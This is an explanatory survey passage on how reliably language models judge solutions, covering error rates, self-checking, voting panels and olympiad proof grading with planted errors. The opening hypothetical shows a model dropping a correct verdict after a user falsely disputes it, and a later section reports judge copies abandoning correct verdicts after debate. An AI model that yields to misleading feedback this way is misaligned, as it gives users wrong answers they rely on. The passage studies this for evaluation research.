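# How reliably language models judge whether a solution is correct, and what misleading feedback does to their verdicts

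## What it means to judge a solution, and how judgement is scored

A large language model is a computer system that learns from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. People mostly give these models problems to solve, but a model can also read a problem with a finished solution and judge whether the solution is correct. Developers use these judgements to pick the best of several candidate answers, grade written work, and train other models. The value of the judgements depends on how often they are correct and on whether the model keeps a correct judgement when someone disputes it.

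In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people, including herself. Half of them have 3 sodas each, two have 4 each and one has 5. How many sodas are left over? The correct answer is 14, because Tina starts with 36 and the six people drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021), which introduced GSM8K, includes a worked solution to this problem that arrives at 11. It calculates the sodas drunk as 5 + 9 + 8 + 3 = 25, but nobody drank the last 3.

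Suppose a model reads the problem and the printed solution and replies that the solution is incorrect because of the stray 3. The user objects that the published answer is 11, so the solution must be right. The model then withdraws its finding and calls the solution correct.

A model that produces a solution is a solver. The model that checks the solution is the judge, and its decision ("correct" or "incorrect") is the verdict. Many papers call the two roles generator and verifier, and one model can fill both. The user's objection is an example of misleading feedback, a message that misstates whether the preceding answer or verdict is right. Here the verdict then changes from right to wrong, which is called a harmful flip.

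### Two kinds of error

A judge can accept a wrong solution (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). Two rates describe how well it avoids them. The true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. The true negative rate, or TNR, is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, write the judge as a function V that takes a problem and a solution and returns 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, which gives:

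TPR = probability that V = 1, given a correct solution

TNR = probability that V = 0, given a wrong solution

The false-rejection rate is then 1 − TPR, and the false-acceptance rate is 1 − TNR. In their experiments, the judge sees no answer key, and a solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the experimenters' key. Any mistake in the key therefore affects the score. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K's problems contain errors that break them. The soda problem seems to be one of these, and a judge that rightly rejected its printed solution would be marked wrong.

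Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. If p is the share of correct solutions in the test, then

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR

so accuracy depends on the mix of solutions as well as on the judge. Balanced accuracy removes the mix by giving the two rates equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

A hypothetical judge accepts 95% of correct solutions and rejects 40% of wrong ones. It judges 100 solutions from a solver that gets 80 right, then 100 from a solver that gets only 30 right.

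| | 80 of 100 correct | 30 of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 76 | 28.5 |
| Correct solutions rejected | 4 | 1.5 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 12 | 42 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 8 | 28 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 56.5% |
| Accuracy of a judge that accepts everything | 80% | 30% |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Share of accepted solutions that are wrong | 13.6% | 59.6% |

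The judge's accuracy of 84% is only four points above the 80% it would get by accepting every solution unread. The bottom row matters most to anyone who acts on the verdicts. About one in seven accepted solutions is wrong with the stronger solver, and about three in five with the weaker one, even though the judge is the same. Of the solutions it rejects, a third are correct with the stronger solver, but only about 5% with the weaker one. To decide how far to trust a particular verdict, a user needs a rough idea of how often the solver is right, as well as the judge's TPR and TNR.

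The example simplifies by holding the two rates fixed. Zhou and colleagues found that judges recognise correct solutions less often on harder problems and catch fewer of the errors that stronger solvers make, so rates measured on one solver's work may not hold for another's.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a further reason to prefer the balanced figure. Developers often use a judge to compare two solvers, by counting how much of each one's work the judge accepts. If the true share of correct solutions is x, the judge reports

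TPR × x + (1 − TNR) × (1 − x)

and a true difference between two solvers shrinks by the factor TPR + TNR − 1. Statisticians call this factor Youden's J; it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and it ranks judges exactly as balanced accuracy does. For the judge in the table, J is 0.35. It accepts 88 solutions from the stronger solver and 70.5 from the weaker one, so a real gap of 50 points appears as a gap of 17.5.

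Choosing a judge by plain accuracy can also mean choosing the worse one. Collot and colleagues describe 1,000 model responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, while a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because violations are rare and missing them lowers the score only slightly. The first has higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.

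Another correction, used in *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), takes the judge's accuracy at a given mix of correct and incorrect solutions and subtracts the accuracy of always giving the likelier verdict. On this measure, the judge in the table scores 4 points with the stronger solver and minus 13.5 with the weaker one, where rejecting every solution would be 70% accurate. The measure is harsher than balanced accuracy and useful for deciding whether to deploy a judge at a known error rate. However, it treats accepting a wrong solution and rejecting a correct one as equally serious, which they often are not.

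Judges with opposite faults can get similar balanced accuracies, because the measure averages the two rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated judging, cites a language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on a set of competition problems. It also cites a specialised scoring model that, on different data, accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Their balanced accuracies are about 75% and 79%. Some researchers therefore report the harmonic mean of TPR and TNR, which falls sharply when either rate is low (for the judge in the table it is 56%, against a balanced accuracy of 67.5%). The safest practice is to report both rates.

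### Why a test needs correct and wrong solutions

Some tests of judging contain only wrong solutions and count how many the judge catches. A judge that always answers "incorrect" scores 100% on such a test, although its verdicts carry no information. Its TNR is 1 and its TPR is 0, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

Real models have come close to this. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to check 500 proposed colourings of graphs. A correct colouring gives different colours to any two points joined by a line, and uses as few colours as possible. GPT-4 called 30 of the colourings correct, but only 5 of those were, out of 118 correct colourings in the full set. Its TPR was therefore about 4% and its TNR about 93%. Scored on the wrong colourings alone, GPT-4 would have looked like an excellent judge, but its balanced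 accuracy was just under 49%, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

The same thing can happen less visibly in newer models. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) gave three open models worked solutions to simple linear equations, some of which took valid but roundabout routes, such as doubling both sides before collecting terms. Among the roundabout solutions, Qwen3-14B rejected 68% of those that contained an error and ended in a wrong answer, but it also rejected 84% of those that contained no error. The 68% alone suggests a fair ability to spot mistakes, but the two figures together suggest that the solutions' unusual form drove many of the rejections.

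A test made only of correct solutions misleads in the opposite direction, because a judge that accepts everything gets a perfect score. In *CHAMP* (2024), models checked 270 correct reference solutions to competition problems. GPT-4 wrongly flagged mistakes in 190 of them. Google's PaLM 2 Medium flagged none, but it had also failed to find mistakes where they existed, so this result is weak evidence that it judges well. Such permissive judges are common on hard material. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that as judges get weaker on olympiad-level proofs, their TPR approaches 1 and their TNR approaches 0.

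TNR also depends on how obvious the errors in the wrong solutions are. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London", so a high TNR on crude errors is weak evidence that a model will catch subtle ones.

### Verdicts, wrong steps and grades

Judging whether a solution is correct can mean checking only the final answer or checking every step that leads to it. Mazdarani and Toxtli separate the two with what they call tricky solutions. One of these starts from 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, moves correctly to 2x + 7 = −5, then writes 2x = −10 instead of 2x = −12, and finishes with x = −6. The final answer is right, since both sides of the original equation equal −17 when x = −6, but the derivation is invalid, so a judge should accept this solution only if it is judging the answer alone.

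Such cases also occur outside artificial tests. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read model-written solutions whose final answers were correct. The experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K problems and in 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. A correct final answer is therefore good evidence of a correct solution on easy arithmetic but not on olympiad problems, many of which ask for a proof and have no final answer to compare.

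Finding the first wrong step is harder than judging whether a whole solution is correct. In the soda solution, that step is the sum of 25. The next line, 36 − 25 = 11, is correct arithmetic on a wrong number, and readers could disagree about whether to call it an error. Zheng and colleagues therefore ask only for the earliest error, with a special output for solutions that contain none. A judge can correctly reject a solution but point to the wrong line, so scores on the two tasks differ. On the olympiad-level proofs of Pandit and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on whole solutions and 70.6% on locating the first error.

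A grade gives credit for partial success. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, ask models for a mark from 0 to 7, either with a reference solution and a marking scheme or with neither. TPR and TNR do not apply directly, because a mark of 5 where the expert gave 6 is a smaller mistake than a mark of 0. The usual measures therefore give more credit to marks closer to the expert's. Experts also differ with each other. Two annotators gave exactly the same mark to 58% of the proofs in the study's hand-made set, and came within one point on 85%. Turning grades into verdicts requires a cut-off, which affects which proofs count as correct. Under the strict rule that Pandit and colleagues apply, one faulty step makes the whole solution incorrect, so a proof that earns 6 points out of 7 because of a small gap would be judged incorrect.

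### Why judging might be easier than solving

Research on language models as judges of worked solutions began in earnest in 2021 with a paper by Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI. They first trained a solver on GSM8K for two passes through the data. They then drew 100 solutions from it for each training problem, labelled each by its final answer alone, and trained a separate model, the judge, to output the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, the solver produced 100 candidates and the system returned the one the judge scored highest. This improved performance about as much as making the solver 30 times bigger. Performance began to fall beyond roughly 400 candidates, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to incorrect solutions that happen to get high scores from the judge.

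Part of their case for the method was that checking is "a simpler task than generation in general". That belief usually rests on computational complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly confirm any yes answer if given the right evidence. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly without such evidence. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but no quick method of solving.

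That claim is about problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition quick to check. For other tasks, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually halts, since a single line that prints a number will do, but no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

In practice, someone who orders a program can reject any that does not obviously halt, which removes much of the difficulty. This works less well if faulty work can look obviously sound, which becomes more likely when a solver learns from whether a judge accepts its output. Ordinary mathematics falls between the two examples. Anyone can check x = −6 by substitution, but checking the 14 sodas means doing the sum again, and checking a long proof means confirming each inference and noticing any missing case.

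Neither argument establishes what a language model can do. Complexity theory describes how the work of the best possible algorithm grows as problems get larger, and the halting result rules out a method that works for all programs. A language model is a trained system that makes mistakes in both solving and checking, and the problems it meets are limited in size. It may fail to carry out a short check that exists, and it may judge most everyday programs correctly even though no method covers every case. Papers still assume that checking is easier than solving for models too. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) takes this as an axiom because most people believe P ≠ NP and models agree with most people. That reasoning suggests a model will repeat the belief, but it is hardly evidence about the model's skill.

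Stechly and colleagues tested this assumption with graph colouring, a standard hard problem in NP. Checking a proposed colouring for clashes takes only one pass through the list of edges. GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 such problems, and when shown a correct colouring for each of the same 100 graphs, it accepted 2. The researchers had argued beforehand that complexity should not matter to a model to the extent that it retrieves approximate matches from its training text. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the result is no guide to current judges, but it shows that a check that is easy on paper need not be easy for a model. Comparing solving and checking in general also requires a common scale, because random guessing gets half of all verdicts right on a balanced test but solves almost nothing.

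## How accurate verdicts are when the final answer can be checked

Verdicts are easiest to score on problems with a single final answer that the researchers already know.

### One judgement from start to finish

In one problem from the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, so there are 36 equally likely pairs. The sum is even if both choose an odd prime (25 pairs) or both choose 2 (one pair), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

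GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, overlooked the pair of twos. It wrote that both numbers must be odd, counted 25 pairs and answered 25/36. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). Its prompt told it to act as an impartial judge, identify any mistakes, ignore length and formatting, explain its thinking and end with "Correct" or "Incorrect". The judge agreed that both numbers must be odd, confirmed that 5 × 5 = 25 and 6 × 6 = 36, and accepted the solution. The answer key gives 13/18, so this was a false acceptance.

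The same judge also read a solution by Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. The solution listed every case correctly, including that a 2 and an odd prime make an odd sum, but then added the probabilities of all the cases and concluded that the sum is always even. The judge identified the contradiction, calculated 26/36 itself and rejected the solution. It could evidently solve the problem, but it did not do so when it read GPT-4o's tidier solution.

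### Two ways to reach a verdict

A judge can solve the problem itself and compare answers, or it can check the given steps for errors. These methods fail in different ways, and many written checks mix them.

Suppose a judge only compares answers. It solves the problem correctly with probability s, and when it fails on a problem that the solver also got wrong, it lands on the solver's wrong answer with probability m. Then

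TPR = s

TNR = 1 − (1 − s) × m

On an open-ended maths problem, m is usually small because many wrong answers are possible. Such a judge would catch most wrong solutions, but it would also reject almost every correct solution to a problem it cannot solve.

GPT-4o made this kind of error when judging a solution to a probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which are the colour Alice moved, so the answer is 1/3. A small model gave that answer. GPT-4o agreed that there were six possible outcomes and two favourable ones, but put the probability at 1/5 and rejected the solution.

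Zhou and colleagues measured how common this is by sampling 5,000 correct solutions at each level of difficulty and having another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read GPT-4o's written checks of them. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solving, and the share was lower on easier problems. By this count, these mistakes explain a large part of the false rejections, but less than half.

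Comparing answers works less well on multiple-choice questions, where the judge and the solution often pick the same wrong option. With three options, a judge that always picks a wrong one will match a wrong solution about half the time. Its TPR is 0 and its TNR is about 50%, so its balanced accuracy is about 25%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Zhou and colleagues offer this as the reason judges scored below 50% on their hardest logic questions, some of which had three options. With ten options, the same judge's balanced accuracy would be about 44%.

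A judge that checks the steps does not have to find the answer alone, but it is exposed to the solver's reasoning. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found signs of this in 16 open models with at most 14 billion parameters. They showed each judge the reference answer, which makes the task much easier than the one Zhou and colleagues set. One prompt asked for a one-word verdict on the final answer, within 10 tokens (words or pieces of words). Another allowed up to 8,192 tokens of step-by-step reasoning.

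On maths problems, 8 of the 13 judges tested both ways were more accurate when they gave a quick verdict than when they reasoned at length. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a set of altered GSM8K problems fell from 96.0% to 85.5% when it did so. Its errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer, where it followed the plausible steps to a wrong verdict. Longer reasoning helped more often on commonsense questions. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, which tests what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to.

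Telling the judge to solve the problem first does not fully separate the two methods, because the solution is already in its prompt. Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B this instruction, and it still caught fewer errors from stronger solvers.

### Harder problems and stronger solvers

That result comes from a larger experiment in which 15 models judged one another's solutions and their own. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, all from 2024 and 2025. Each model wrote 64 solutions to each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning in everyday language. The experiment measured a problem's difficulty by the average share of correct solutions across all the models. The judges read eight solutions from each solver, four correct and four wrong where the solver had produced enough of both.

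TPR rose steadily as problems became easier, while TNR showed no consistent trend. A judge that solves each problem itself and compares answers would show much the same pattern. Its TPR equals its own success rate, which is higher on easier problems, while its TNR hardly depends on that rate as long as wrong answers rarely match each other. For two reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, TNR also improved on easier problems.

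The solver's strength affected how often judges rejected wrong solutions (TNR) more than how often they accepted correct ones (TPR). To compare solvers fairly, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every solver had produced at least one wrong solution. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. TNR fell with stronger solvers for nearly all the judges, in all three subject areas. TPR was mostly above 70% and rose slightly with stronger solvers.

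With a TNR of 17%, the judge probably followed the solver's steps and found them convincing, as it did with the primes, rather than working out its own answer and comparing the two. Comparing answers would give that rate only if the judge reached the same wrong answer as the solver on 83% of the incorrect solutions.

Strong solvers' errors are hard to catch because they leave few visible signs. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical knowledge, and missing final answers. These flaws became rarer as solvers got stronger. When a solution overlooks a case at the start and reasons correctly from there, no line contradicts another, so the judge has to think of the missing case itself. Errors in the answer keys could also contribute. If a key is wrong, every solver will seem wrong on that problem, but a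 strong solver's solution may be right.

All these models are now well behind the leading ones, so the rates are a poor guide to current judges. The two patterns may still apply, since both held on mathematics when Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with a larger judge, Qwen3-235B.

### When a stronger judge adds little

Models that solve more problems are generally better judges, but how much better depends on how hard the problems are. On problems that the models solved 40–50% of the time on average, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's own success rate.

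On hard mathematics, the accuracy of verdicts levelled off as models got better at solving the problems. In one difficult group, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both judged solutions with a balanced accuracy of about 70%. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points, so a model that can solve a problem can still miss an error in someone else's solution.

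These differences affect whether an expensive judge is worth paying for. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter out solutions judged incorrect, then measured how much the share of correct solutions rose. The smaller judge could replace GPT-4o mainly on very easy problems, on very hard ones and with strong solvers, where the two gave similar improvements but neither raised the share by more than about 10 points.

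Filtering helped weak to middling solvers most, since they make errors that a judge can detect and produce enough correct solutions to keep. On 181 moderately easy maths problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap fell to 2.5 points.

### A model's own solutions and those of others

Developers often ask a model to check its own work, because this requires no second model. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared this with having models judge other models' solutions. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. The main comparison covered 21 models from four families, or groups of related models of different sizes: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1.

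They measured the benefit of a judge by what they call verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

The hypothetical judge from the previous section has a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 40%. If the solver is right 80% of the time, 86.4% of the solutions this judge accepts are correct, a gain of 6.4 percentage points. If the solver is right 30% of the time, the gain is 10.4 points. This gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the judge accepted a solution. Lu and colleagues tested the estimate by running this procedure on 144 pairs of solver and judge. The predicted gains tracked the real ones, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

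Models gained least from judging their own solutions, somewhat more from judging those of other models in their family, and most from judging those of other families. Models that were better at solving problems gave more accurate verdicts overall, but they accepted more of the wrong solutions from themselves or their own family and slightly fewer of those from other families. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, the strongest in the study, gained almost nothing from checking their own work.

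One possible reason is that these models already check themselves while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. An error left in a Qwen3 solution has often survived one check by the same model, so a second check is less likely to find it. However, the presence of these phrases does not establish that a real check follows.

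Similarity between solver and judge may also matter. For 12 of the models, Lu and colleagues converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its content, then measured how closely the lists from two models matched. Judges accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions were more like their own, both within and between families. Between families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. Shared habits of reasoning could explain these results, because a judge that solves the problem itself would be more likely to reach the same wrong answer, and a judge that reads the solution would be more likely to see steps it would have written itself.

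Part of the advantage of judging other families may come from their solvers being weaker. When a strong model judges other families, many of the solutions come from weaker models than itself. Those solutions have more room for improvement and, as Zhou and colleagues found, more visible errors. Solver accuracy also complicates the finding that further training in reasoning reduced the gain from self-judging, because that training raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy as solvers by 35.4 points, which left fewer errors to remove. A cleaner test would give each judge solutions from its own family and from another, by solvers of equal accuracy.

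The gain also varied by task. It was higher for maths problems, Sudoku and logic puzzles in which the solver must satisfy several conditions at once than for questions about facts or specialist knowledge. A judge can check a completed Sudoku grid against the rules without knowing how to fill one in, but it usually needs to know the fact to check the answer to a factual question.

### Too much acceptance or too much rejection

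The three most accurate quick judges in *SLMJury* were Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, each giving a one-word verdict. All three were right about 89–90% of the time, and in 60–65% of their errors they accepted an incorrect solution.

The imbalance may be larger than it looks, because the solvers were probably right more often than wrong. If 80 of every 100 solutions were correct, a judge with 89.5% accuracy would make 10 or 11 errors. It would accept six or seven of the 20 wrong solutions (about a third) and reject about four of the 80 correct ones (about 5%).

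Some of these false acceptances may be scoring errors, however. A program extracted each solution's final answer and counted the solution as wrong if it found none. If it missed a correct answer because of an unusual format, a judge that accepted the solution would be recorded as making a false acceptance. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, the three judges scored 79.5%, 79.4% and 79.4%, even though they were given the correct answer. Such close agreement on an easy comparison suggests that some of the labels were wrong.

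Models that judge computer code can also make the opposite error, often rejecting correct programs. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models descriptions of programming tasks with correct programs, and asked whether each program met its description. The models saw no test results. One prompt asked only for a verdict, a longer one also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for corrected code as well if the verdict was negative. The table gives the share of correct programs that each model accepted on two standard sets of short Python tasks.

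| Judge and task set | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 52.4% | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 63.7% | 38.2% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 59.1% | 56.7% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 66.5% | 64.9% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HumanEval | 78.0% | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MBPP | 56.9% | 66.1% | 55.3% |

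With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected almost nine in ten correct HumanEval programs. Jin and Chen attribute this to a bias towards correction, in which asking the model to explain and repair a program leads it to treat the program as broken. The effect was much smaller for the other two models, and Claude accepted more MBPP programs when it had to explain its verdict.

The two studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. Jin and Chen scored only correct programs, so their results give TPRs but no TNRs. Even so, a judge that accepts only 11% of correct programs clearly leans towards rejection.

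The wording of the prompt is one likely cause. Laddha and colleagues added instructions that gave the judge a persona. A lenient persona, which called for partial credit, cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 86.8% to 76.6% because the model accepted wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. A strict persona cut the accuracy of Phi-4-mini from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned at length, because it rejected correct solutions. The strongest judges were hardly affected. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B's quick verdicts varied by only 0.08 points across six personas.

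The prompt's wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the prompt of Zhou and colleagues also told judges to identify mistakes, and most of the judges, including GPT-4o, still accepted the large majority of correct solutions. The kind of solution being judged probably matters too. The judges in *SLMJury* could compare each solution with a reference answer, and a match is a reason to accept. A judge of code has to decide whether a program does everything its description requires, including in unusual cases that the description may not mention. It can nearly always find an input that the programmer might have handled differently, and a prompt that asks for a repair makes it more likely to treat this as a defect.

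Jin and Chen reduced the false rejections with a prompt that asks the judge to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code actually does, and then compare the two. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct HumanEval programs rose from 52.4% to 85.4%, but results varied between models, and Gemini's acceptance on MBPP fell from 66.5% to 62.5%. Without a TNR, we can't rule out that GPT-4o simply accepted more programs, including broken ones. Testing such a prompt on programs known to be broken before adopting it would help show whether this is the case.

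### A different judge, or several

The results of Lu and colleagues favour a judge from a different family than the solver, especially if the solver is a strong reasoning model. A developer can easily test the choice on a few hundred problems with known answers, by having each candidate judge read the solver's work once and comparing the gains. Zhou and colleagues chose between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B similarly, by measuring balanced accuracy on half of the problems. Where the two scored close together, the smaller judge was nearly as good a filter on the other half.

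Another remedy is to take a majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, and the extra judges add only cost. Between these extremes, the value of a vote depends on the correlation r between the judges' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. By a standard formula, K votes steady the result about as much as

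K / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

independent votes would.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured this correlation by asking the same model to judge the same item several times. Most of the tasks asked which of two responses was better, so the figures may not carry over exactly to verdicts of correct or incorrect. On one such task, the correlation was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. Five votes from a Qwen3 model were therefore about as informative as one independent vote, and five from a MiniMax model about as informative as 1.3 or 1.4. Predictions of the combined vote's accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 points when they assumed the votes were independent, and by 0.8 points when they allowed for the correlation.

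Repeated votes from one model remove only the errors that vary between attempts. If a solution overlooks a case and the judge also misses it every time, every vote will wrongly accept the solution. Yang and colleagues found that even panels of different models, which should do better, were less accurate than they would have been if the models' errors were independent.

Laddha and colleagues reached a similar result with actual verdicts of correct or incorrect. They formed all ten possible panels of three from their five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the worst 88.82%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. They conclude that the top judges share most of their mistakes. All five judges came from two model families, Qwen3 and Phi-4, so the panels were less varied than they might have been. Any wrong labels would also look like shared mistakes, because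 every good judge would be marked wrong on them and voting could not correct this.

Letting the judges discuss their verdicts did not help either. Laddha and colleagues had three judges read each other's arguments and revise their verdicts over up to five rounds. The best group, three copies of Qwen3-4B with different amounts of randomness in their output, reached 87.0% accuracy, while a single copy reached 87.8%. The losses came from solutions on which the copies disagreed at first. In 35–40% of those cases, a copy that had started with the right verdict gave it up after reading the others' mistaken arguments.

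## How well models judge reasoning steps and proofs

A problem that asks for a proof has no final answer, so a judge can't check a solution by solving the problem and comparing answers. It has to follow the argument and notice any false step, gap or unproved claim.

The flaw can be small. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof first establishes that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, but a later lemma (an intermediate result) uses this as if all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second, so the lemma is unsupported. To notice this, a judge has to compare what the lemma assumes with what the proof established earlier.

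Whether a flaw makes a proof incorrect also depends on the standard. Human judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs, were told to count a proof as correct if it would earn at least 5 out of 7 points. A small, easily fixed slip is acceptable, but omitting heavy algebra or calling a step trivial when it isn't immediately obvious is not. Under Hard2Verify's one-faulty-step rule, the small slip would make the whole proof incorrect. Experts also disagree sometimes. Ospanov and colleagues cite a figure of about 90% for expert agreement on correct-or-incorrect verdicts in competition mathematics.

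### Marking schemes and agreement on grades

A marking scheme lists what earns or loses points on a problem. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for a proof that, for every large enough odd n, every base-2n digit of a fixed power of n exceeds a given number. Under its marking scheme, a formula for the digits earns one point.

A marking scheme written around one solution can be unfair to solutions that take a different approach. A grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) therefore puts the validity of the reasoning above the marking scheme. The reference solution indicates how much detail is enough, but other techniques are acceptable.

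Quadratic weighted kappa measures how well two sets of grades agree. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones and corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = 1 − D / E

D is the average squared difference between the judge's mark and the expert's mark for the same proof, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. E is the same average taken over every pairing of one of the judge's marks with one of the expert's, whether or not they are for the same proof. The usual formula also divides both D and E by 49, the largest possible squared difference on a scale from 0 to 7, but this doesn't change the result.

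Suppose an expert and three hypothetical judges mark four proofs:

| | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 | Proof 4 | Kappa with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | |
| Judge A | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 0.96 |
| Judge B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 0.25 |
| Judge C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

For judge B, D is 10.5 and E is 14, so kappa is 0.25. Judge B ranks the proofs in almost the right order, and its marks correlate at 0.92 with the expert's, but it gives two poor proofs 5 and 6 points. Judge C gives every proof full marks and gets a kappa of 0, just as a judge that accepts every solution gets a balanced accuracy of 50%.

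### Olympiad proofs with planted errors

Ospanov and colleagues used kappa to compare models with experts on 48 solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. They started from a correct reference solution, chose a target mark, and planted errors that should lower the solution to that mark. The 71 errors included 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems and 8 slips in calculation. With this method, the location of each error and the points it should lose are known, but the errors may differ from those that models make in their own proofs.

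Kappa between the two expert annotators was 0.76. The study tested 20 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. Even with the reference solution and marking scheme, every model stayed below 0.70, the study's minimum, which comes from automated scoring in education. Without these aids, the best model reached 0.53.

On single attempts with both aids, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 0.63, GPT-5 0.56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.51 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.47. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 0.06. Most models marked too generously. GPT-5 gave about one point too many on average, Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 and GPT-4o 3.1, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few.

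The marks were generous even though each solution was an altered copy of the reference, so comparing the two texts should have exposed many of the changes. The reference and scheme helped some models, raising DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 0.40 to 0.63. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed, and some smaller models did worse because they often failed to follow the reference and made up content.

Because there were only six problems, the ranking of the models and the exact gap between the best model and the experts are uncertain. Such a small sample can't easily explain the experts' large lead over most of the models.

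### Generating errors, training graders and choosing a mark

Planting errors by hand is slow, so Ospanov and colleagues also automated it with a procedure called TROJAN:

1. A model (Claude Opus 4.6) receives a problem, its reference solution, the marking scheme and a target number of points for each item in the scheme.
2. It paraphrases the parts that should earn full marks and puts errors into the rest.
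3. With a different prompt, the same model checks whether the errors match the target marks and suggests changes.
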